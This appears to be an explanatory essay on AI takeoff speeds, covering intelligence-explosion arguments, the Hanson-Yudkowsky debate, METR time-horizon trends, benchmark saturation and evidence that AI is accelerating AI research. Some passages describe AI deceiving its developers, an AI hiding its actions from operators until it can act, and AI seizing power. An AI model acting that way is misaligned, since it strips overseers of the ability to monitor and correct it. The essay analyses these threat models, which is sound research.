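# AI takeoff: would capability grow smoothly, what could slow it, and would it turn into power?

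## What does "takeoff" mean, and what must be true for one AI to become dominant quickly?

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. It is part of a scenario researchers have argued over since the 1960s, in which AI systems learn to do AI research, progress speeds up, and within months or a few years one system, or the company or government that controls it, has more power than everyone else combined.

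"Fast" and "slow" describe how long takeoff lasts, but people attach very different numbers to them. According to the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* used "fast" for minutes to days, "moderate" for months or years, and "slow" for decades or centuries. A two-year takeoff would alarm most people, but it counts as moderate on that scale.

### Capability and impact

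Tom Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is one of the most detailed treatments of the subject. It distinguishes capability takeoff, which is how fast AI systems improve, from impact takeoff, which is how fast their effects on the economy, science or military power grow. Davidson measures economic impact takeoff from when AI adds about $5 trillion a year to world output to when it has caused a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, for instance by raising the rate of economic growth about tenfold.

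Either capability or impact can grow faster than the other. Regulation and caution could keep very capable systems out of most workplaces for decades, so a fast capability takeoff would have slow effects. Or businesses could adopt each new generation of AI faster than the last, so that impact catches up quickly. In Davidson's extreme case, rules block almost all economic use of AI until a system with hostile goals suddenly seizes power. Economic output can also understate capability because production needs more than cognitive labour. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold as long as physical capital and technology stay fixed.

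*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures capability by the share of cognitive tasks AI could "readily" automate, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that the switch would be profitable and that an organisation could make it within a year if it tried. Takeoff is the time it takes to go from 20% of tasks to 100%. In Davidson's simulations the median was 2.9 years, with a tenth of the runs taking less than 0.8 years and another tenth more than 12.5. Bostrom measures takeoff from a later starting point, human-level AI, to superintelligence. Davidson guessed that this would take less than a year.

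### Good's argument and the step he assumed

The idea that AI could drive its own takeoff goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and he concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

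Good's argument is close to true by definition up to the first improved machine. But an explosion also requires each better designer to find the next improvement soon enough, which Good took for granted. Suppose each new design is 10% more able than the last, and the first takes a month to find. If each later design takes half as long to find as the one before, there is an explosion, because any number of improvements fit inside two months. If each takes twice as long, machines are still designing better machines, but ten improvements take 85 years and produce a machine about 2.6 times as able as the original.

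The philosopher David Chalmers named the missing assumption the proportionality thesis. It holds that increases in a designer's intelligence bring proportionate increases in the intelligence of what it designs. Critics deny that this happens automatically. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) discusses the objections of the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who argues that being good at a task differs from being good at improving one's ability at it. A system might also improve itself forever without becoming much more capable, just as the sum 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never passes 2.

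In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed treating takeoff as a question about returns on investment. He borrowed the number k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, a chain reaction dies out. The first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, ran at a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons arrived late. Without that delay, output would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k.

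By analogy, Yudkowsky described three outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", each further gain requires exponentially more computing, and self-improvement peters out. In "combustion", returns are just above the threshold, and AI adds to economic growth gradually. In an "explosion", returns are well above the threshold and the system can reinvest them at once, by rewriting its software or acquiring existing computers, without waiting for a new chip factory. As evidence that high returns are possible, Yudkowsky noted that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken for the step before. That is suggestive about brains, but it doesn't establish the value of k for AI research, where k depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

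### The dispute over a sudden, local jump

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects an argument that the two began on a blog in 2008. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability", which would take weeks or hours and happen within a single project, a "brain in a box in a basement". He reasoned that an AI could rewrite the algorithms it uses to invent things, whereas human inventions such as writing and science have left the brain unchanged.

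Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, replied with the case of Douglas Engelbart. In the 1960s Engelbart's team set out to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. It produced the mouse and a working hypertext system, then lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community. He accepted that growth could speed up sharply, and counted three past events (the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry) in which it had become a hundred or more times faster. But he doubted that one small group would outgrow the rest of the world. Edinburgh, for example, gained something from being early to the industrial revolution, but it also needed its trading partners, and others could copy it.

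*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the predictions in that debate, scored Hanson slightly ahead, partly because computing power turned out to matter far more than Yudkowsky expected. Commenters contested several of the calls. Neither man wrote his predictions to be scored, so the result is little evidence on the main question, which concerns AI that can do AI research.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, takes a position between them. He thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely, according to the notes in *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*. But he argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that it would build up across many developers over years. His reasoning was that a slightly worse version of any technology is easier to make, so somebody makes it first, and a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would already change the world a great deal.

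Yudkowsky attacked that inference in 2021, in a long written exchange with Christiano. He wrote that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology of humans but nowhere near 10% of the impact. Some abilities also pay off only past a threshold. For example, an AI that can hide 95% of its actions from its operators has reason to wait until it can hide all of them before it acts. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers optimise for it directly and so tend to get steady progress. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point, because a fairly small genetic change did produce very general intelligence, and engineers might stumble on something similar. The chimpanzee case shows that such a jump can happen, but it is weaker evidence of how often one happens when thousands of people are measuring progress and spending money on whatever works.

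### Christiano's test, and why continuous growth can be fast

Christiano made his view testable by defining takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% in recent decades, so even a slow takeoff would mean faster world growth than anyone alive has seen. If each doubling then took half as long as the one before, output would double in four years, then two, then one, and the three doublings would take seven years in total.

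World output has mostly followed the gradual pattern. AI Impacts looked for exceptions, meaning periods in which output doubled without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and most likely another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, both around the spread of farming. Exceptions are therefore rare, though the output estimates for those millennia are crude.

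Christiano's test measures output, which can jump suddenly even when AI grows smoothly. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* explains that AI can grow steadily for years while it is too small a part of the economy to noticeably affect total output. Suppose AI makes up 2% of world output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows at 3%. An economy of 102 units becomes 123 after one year and 306 after two. Output more than doubles in the second year, after growing by only about a third over the previous four years. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, even though the AI sector grew exponentially at a constant rate throughout.

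Davidson's model illustrates the same point for capability, since it assumes no jumps. He guessed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as AI able to do 20% of them. In his best-guess simulation, crossing that gap took about 12 years with human investment alone, and about 5 years when AI automated part of the research along the way. The length of a takeoff depends on how far capability has to grow and how fast it grows, and continuous growth doesn't determine either.

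Yudkowsky rejected any measure of takeoff based on economic output. He expected ordinary growth to continue until an AI kills everyone, in which case output would never double within four years, however gradually the technology had improved.

### The chain of premises

The best-known recent story of a fast takeoff is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario based on forecasts that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In 2025, OpenBrain's AI agents are unreliable assistants. By 2027 they do most of the company's programming and then most of its research, and each generation helps build the next until they far surpass human experts. China steals one of the models, which makes the American side reluctant to pause, and the company finds signs that its newest system is deceiving it.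 In the "race" ending, the company continues anyway, and AI takes over and wipes out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, it trains safer systems, and a small group of people is left with enormous power. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 because it was their single most likely year for such AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

For a story of this kind to come true, eight things have to hold.

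1. Growth continues. AI keeps getting better at useful work and does not level off near human ability.
2. Research accelerates itself. AI does enough of the work of AI research that each generation shortens the wait for the next.
3. Software limits do not bind. Automated researchers have enough ideas, and enough computing power and time to test them.
4. The gains are general. An AI that becomes superb at AI research also becomes superb at other things, such as engineering, strategy or persuasion.
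5. Physical limits do not bind. Chips, electricity and factories arrive quickly enough, or the AI can do without many more of them.
6. Institutions do not stop it. No company board, court or government halts the process or slows it to an ordinary pace.
7. One actor pulls ahead. Rivals fail to copy, steal or rediscover what the leader has.
8. The lead becomes control. Bostrom's term for a sufficient lead is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

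Someone can think each of these premises is more likely than not and still think the whole story improbable, because the story needs all of them to hold. If six premises are independent and each has a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all six hold is about 12% (0.7^6). For all eight, it is about 6%.

Treating the premises as independent is a strong assumption, however. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each premise has a 90% chance of being true if it is easy and a 50% chance if it is hard. Each premise still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance that all six are true is now 27%, because they tend to be true or false together. Some premises can instead make others less likely. If better software is easy to find, the leader's rivals will find it too, which makes a runaway lead less likely.

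Splitting a claim into steps can also push an estimate too low, an error that forecasters call the multiple-stage fallacy. The probability of each step should assume that all the earlier steps have come true. If AI research is already speeding itself up, for example, the chance that one company pulls ahead may be much higher than it looks today. People also avoid giving probabilities near 100%. Six steps that each deserve 95% have a combined probability of 74%, but a cautious forecaster who gives each one 80% ends up with 26%. The calculation also covers only one route to the outcome. Yudkowsky complained in the 2021 exchange that whenever he sketched a concrete path to disaster, people treated the smallest departure from it as a refutation of his whole view.

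Vivid scenarios can seem more likely than they are, because each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as told. Kokotajlo and colleagues present their scenario as one of many possible futures.

People could also lose control of AI more slowly, which requires fewer assumptions. Firms and governments might hand one decision after another to AI systems because their competitors were doing so, until taking the decisions back became impractical. AI research would not have to accelerate itself, so limits on ideas and experiments would matter much less. No single developer would need to be far ahead, since systems from many companies could together displace human decision-makers. Shortages of chips or electricity would delay the process but might not end it. This scenario still requires that AI capability keep growing and extend to most kinds of work, that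 institutions fail to correct course over decades instead of months, and that AI systems end up with power people can no longer take back.

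## Has AI capability grown smoothly?

People who call AI progress smooth may mean either that it has not stalled or that it has not jumped. A fast takeoff requires capability to keep growing, so a stall before AI can do AI research would prevent one. But it doesn't require jumps. Capability never jumps in Davidson's simulations, yet takeoff lasts less than three years in half of them.

If AI capability grows without jumps, forecasters can extend the trend to estimate when AI will be able to do a given kind of work. Rivals and governments can do the same, which gives them time to catch up or to regulate. Steady growth therefore supports the early premises of the scenario, but it makes it somewhat less likely that one actor will get far ahead before anyone reacts.

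### Steady learning, sudden success

The most regular trend in AI is the fall in language models' loss as the compute used to train them grows. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text, the task it is trained on. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) fitted a power law in which loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is training compute. Under this fit, ten times the compute cuts loss by about 11%, and halving loss takes about a million times the compute. Researchers at DeepMind later added a constant to the formula for the loss that no amount of compute removes.

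Scaling laws are observed patterns and could break, but they have been reliable enough to plan with. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

Users care whether a model finishes a task, and its success rate can rise abruptly while its loss falls slowly. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the task in 0.6% of attempts. At 99% per step it finishes in 37% of attempts, and at 99.9% it finishes in 90%. Someone who recorded only whether the model finished the task would see an ability appear with almost no warning.

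The same arithmetic gives the length of task a model can manage. If the chance of a mistake is e per step, the model has even odds of finishing a task of about 0.69/e steps, so halving the error rate doubles the length. The length is about 14 steps at 95% reliability per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%.

In 2022 and 2023 researchers argued over whether such sudden gains were real. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. For example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on three-digit arithmetic until they reached about 13 billion parameters, when scores rose sharply. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the jumps came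 from the scoring. If a sum with three of its four digits right is marked wrong, steady improvement doesn't show until models get the whole answer right. Giving partial credit removed most of the suddenness.

Scoring is a good explanation of many of the jumps, but the jumps still matter. A cyberattack that gets nine steps out of ten right usually fails, so a model that improves steadily can still become dangerous suddenly. Scoring also may not explain every jump. Du and colleagues (2024) found tests on which models performed at chance level until their loss fell below a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

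### How long a task can AI complete?

The best-known measure of progress on practical work is the time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. At the time, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, as the 100-step example would suggest.

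To measure a horizon, METR pays professionals to do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve to the results, p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is h, the human time at which p is 50%.

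The horizon measures how difficult a task the AI can do, not how long the AI works. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the AI has an even chance at every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The humans used for comparison are also new to each task, so they are more like a freelancer on the first day than an employee who knows the project.

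In January 2026, METR extended its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the trend. The table gives the doubling times from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), with 95% intervals where METR reported them, and the yearly growth each doubling time implies.

| Period | Task collection | Doubling time | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | Original | 196 days (162–223) | 3.6 times |
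| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023 | Extended | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | Extended | 89 days | 17 times |

Growth in AI capability has clearly sped up, but changing only the tasks used to measure it cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. The change lowered the capability estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

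METR soon ran short of hard enough tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on just five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. Within weeks of the extension, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the collection as nearly saturated. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

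When a model is near the top of the task collection, its measured time horizon depends a good deal on choices in the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tested several of these choices on Opus 4.6. The model occasionally failed very easy tasks, which flattened the fitted curve and stretched its far end. When METR replaced those failures with successes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better. Leaving out the publicly available tasks brought it down to about 7 hours. METR had also just corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models by up to a quarter.

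The pace of growth is much less sensitive to these problems. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Plausible errors changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling times by less than 10%. This makes sense because multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time.

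An uneven scale is a more serious problem for the trend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The leading models moved through this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023, which had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, which had one of about an hour. That may explain some of the apparent speed-up, but not all of it, because horizons kept growing quickly afterwards.

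The latest figures come from METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used much longer tasks. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). That is about tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, had predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a large share of computing budgets. A doubling time of 3.6 months is a little longer than the 89 days in the table, but METR had changed the tasks again, so the difference may not reflect a real change in the growth rate.

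These horizons don't carry over directly to ordinary office work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated 80%-success horizons with the horizons OpenAI and Google reported for real work inside the companies. The extrapolations were 33 and 41 times too long. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened more slowly between June and October than extrapolated, so the gap was growing. If that continues, even a perfectly regular trend on METR's tasks will be a poor guide to when AI can take over a job.

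### Tests that wear out, and a score that combines them

Most tests of AI are useful for only a short time. The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, the technology outlet QbitAI reported.

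Steady improvement in ability can produce a rise like that. Test scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, changing slowly near 0% and 100% and quickly in between. If ability had risen at a constant rate over those 14 months, the score would have gone from 25% to 75% in under five months. Someone who followed only this test might conclude that AI was hopeless at research mathematics, then that it had suddenly leapt ahead, and then that it had stopped improving.

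Replacing saturated benchmarks is getting expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Timing two people on every task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into a single capability score. Epoch estimates an ability for each model, and a difficulty and a steepness for each benchmark, by finding the values that best fit all the results together. If a model's ability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its predicted score on that benchmark is 50%. Old and new models have rarely taken the same tests, but models in between have taken some of both, which links them all on one scale. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

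Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. GPT-5 scored 16 points lower a little over a year earlier, so the gain was about 15 points a year, compared with about 17 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Three models are a small sample, but on this index the frontier has risen at a fairly constant rate since mid-2024.

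Progress before that was slower. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures and checked how well each predicted later data. On three of the four (the ECI, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score), two straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine the growth rate precisely. The fourth measure, based on a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

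The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can train models by trial and error because a computer can check the answers. An index also misses any ability its tests don't measure. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave real Epoch assignments to the two models at the top of the ECI, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

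Lewis (2026) objects to all such measures in *General capability*. He argues that no scale of AI capability has equal steps, as a thermometer does, so the same rise in score can mean a huge gain in ability or a trivial one. A higher score still suggests a better model, but it doesn't show how much better. Progress since mid-2024 looks nearly linear when measured in ECI points but explosive when measured in hours of human work.

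This is a strong objection to claims that AI capability has jumped or accelerated, because those claims depend on the size of the steps. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that capability has not stalled, which requires only that new models keep beating old ones at hard tasks. As long as a trend line stays straight, it is also useful for forecasting, whatever its units mean.

### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

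The biggest recent challenge to a steady trend was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the new model represented about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks. Anthropic calculated that its scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before if the faster trend began with Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6, though the second figure rests on hardly any data.

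METR couldn't use its tasks to determine how large the jump was. In May it estimated that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. That interval lies entirely within the one for Opus 4.6.

Todd considered four explanations. The result could be a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up with its rivals. Converting Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale supports the catch-up explanation, because it puts Mythos Preview close to the trend for all developers. Anthropic might also have trained an unusually large model. Mythos Preview cost users about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests that it was about five times as large. A company can bring progress forward by training a larger model, but it can't multiply its spending by five every few months. Todd thought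 these were the most plausible explanations.

His third possibility was that AI had begun to learn general skills for planning and correcting its own mistakes. An AI that catches nearly all its errors could go from tasks lasting weeks to tasks lasting months with little further improvement, so its horizon would grow faster and faster. One reader objected that junior programmers who can handle a project lasting several weeks can't necessarily direct one lasting several years. Longer projects seem to require different skills as well as fewer mistakes.

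The fourth was that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research. Todd doubted the effect was large enough, and Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human researchers.

Tuning to benchmarks may also distort the measurements, since a company's internal tests may reward exactly what it trains its models to do. However, the bias could run the other way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Growth on the company's index since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), but only 1.4 times when all developers were included. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that rivals tuned their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic did.

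Later models suggest both a jump and a steeper trend. Claude Opus 4.7, which followed Mythos Preview within days, was back on the old trend line, as would be expected if much of the jump came from Mythos Preview's size. But METR argued that a jump alone doesn't fit the data from the months since. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate matches the data well. Reasoning models had earlier produced a similar pattern.

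A large training run doesn't always produce a jump in capability. Greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that by August 2025 developers had completed several runs much bigger than GPT-4's, and that none had led to a very large jump.

### Jumps in older technologies

Making six months of progress in two months is a jump of four months, which is tiny by the standards of the main historical study, by AI Impacts. The study examined several dozen technological trends and measured each sudden advance by how many years of progress it represented at the previous rate. By 2020 it had found ten advances that each represented more than a century of progress on at least one measure, and about fifty that were smaller or less certain. The large ones included the first nuclear weapons, which released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives,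 and a superconductor discovered in 1987 that worked at far higher temperatures than its predecessors.

Some of the ten sudden advances had little to do with new science. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was several times larger than any earlier ship because its backers were willing to pay for it. It failed commercially as a passenger liner. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, completed the same year, cut the time to send a message from days to hours or less, but it broke down within weeks. A sudden advance on one measure can therefore have little immediate effect on the world.

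The study doesn't give a fair estimate of how often jumps happen, because AI Impacts looked for trends in which people suspected a jump. Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them harder to find in a fast-moving field. If time horizons grow tenfold a year, a jump worth ten years of progress would have to multiply them by ten billion. A leap from tasks that take a week to tasks that take a working lifetime, about 2,000 times longer, would count as a jump of only a little over three years.

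## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

To improve a model, researchers think of changes that might help, write code to test them, run the experiments and decide what the results mean. AI now does some of each of these tasks at the leading companies. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, though none of them can yet design and build its own successor unaided. Anthropic reports that AI did 1% of its research and development work autonomously in March 2026 and 26% in August. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in September that AI able to do AI research was the company's top priority by a wide margin, ahead of models that sell.

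AI can do a large share of the work without speeding it up much. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). AI also helps people with the other 74%, so the real gain could be larger. But researchers have to wait for experiments to run, and faster coding doesn't give them more chips. Estimates of the speed-up therefore measure either labour uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up researchers' own work, or the acceleration of progress, the factor by which models improve faster as a result. The acceleration of progress is usually much smaller.

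### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on how much progress has accelerated is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company from mid-August, together working the hours of about 2.5 full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

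Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI grew 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Scores for unreleased models raised this estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to 1.9. METR dated each unreleased model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that only these models' scores rule out a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by growth at the old rate.

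The estimate is less certain than its interval suggests. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the interval allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. Other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave figures from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like a speed-up.

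The benchmark scores alone therefore don't establish that progress has doubled. METR also relied on other evidence, but reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures from model training, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check.

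How much weight to give the hidden evidence depends on how far one trusts METR. It kept control of its conclusions, and Mowshowitz notes that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so something they saw probably changed their minds. However, Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic during the period and turned it down, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions. The people who saw all the evidence disagreed about what it meant. Much of the redacted material had several plausible readings, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure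 how to combine it.

### What caused the acceleration?

METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI supplies 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would then be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, from 1.2 to 2 times the earlier pace.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they now try far more of them. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

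*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, offers a different explanation. It observes that the industry's speed-up with reasoning models in 2024 came from OpenAI's models, whose pace roughly doubled. The pace of Anthropic's models didn't change in this way until late 2025, when it roughly doubled too. The frontier as a whole has not doubled its pace twice. If large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused the change at OpenAI, it could have caused the same change at Anthropic a year later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 to AI assistance, because the coding agents of the time were too weak.

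This explanation fits the public data well. It would explain why METR found a factor of 1.9 for Anthropic but only 1.4 for all developers, since Anthropic would largely have been catching up. It is also partly compatible with METR's view that non-AI causes mattered in late 2025. The disagreement is about what has kept the pace high since. Gains from a new training method should shrink as researchers use up the easy improvements, so METR could be right that AI is now the main reason the pace has held. But OpenAI's models kept improving at their new rate after 2024 without much help from AI, so a lasting change in the trend doesn't by itself show that AI is responsible. If AI is the cause, Anthropic's trend should keep getting steeper as its models improve, and other companies with similar models should speed up as well, whereas a one-off change in training would leave the trend straight.

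### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Each of the three steps in her calculation relies on an assumption that could be wrong.

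Cotra first separates software from hardware. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so if efficiency grows exponentially at rate a and training compute at rate c, effective compute grows at a + c. To double that rate while c stays the same, efficiency has to grow at 2a + c, which is 2 + c/a times its old rate. Software progress must therefore be 3 times as fast as before if software and hardware used to contribute equally, or 2.5 times as fast if software contributed twice as much as hardware. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3, because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. This step assumes that capability scores follow effective compute and that training compute is growing no faster than before, which METR's finding supports.

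Cotra then converts the speedup in software progress into a labour uplift. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and she assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally. In the standard Cobb-Douglas formula, the pace of software progress is then proportional to L^0.5 × X^0.5, where L is labour and X is experiment compute. With X unchanged, doubling the pace takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, which gives her estimate of a labour uplift of 4 to 9.

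The result is very sensitive to the exponent. If labour had an exponent of 0.7, an uplift of 2.7 to 4.8 would be enough, while an exponent of 0.3 would require an uplift of 10 to 39. The formula also assumes that extra labour can always make up for scarce compute. If it can't, then beyond some point no amount of labour would produce the observed speed-up. But if Anthropic's experiment compute has been growing faster than it used to, a smaller contribution from AI would be enough to explain the speed-up.

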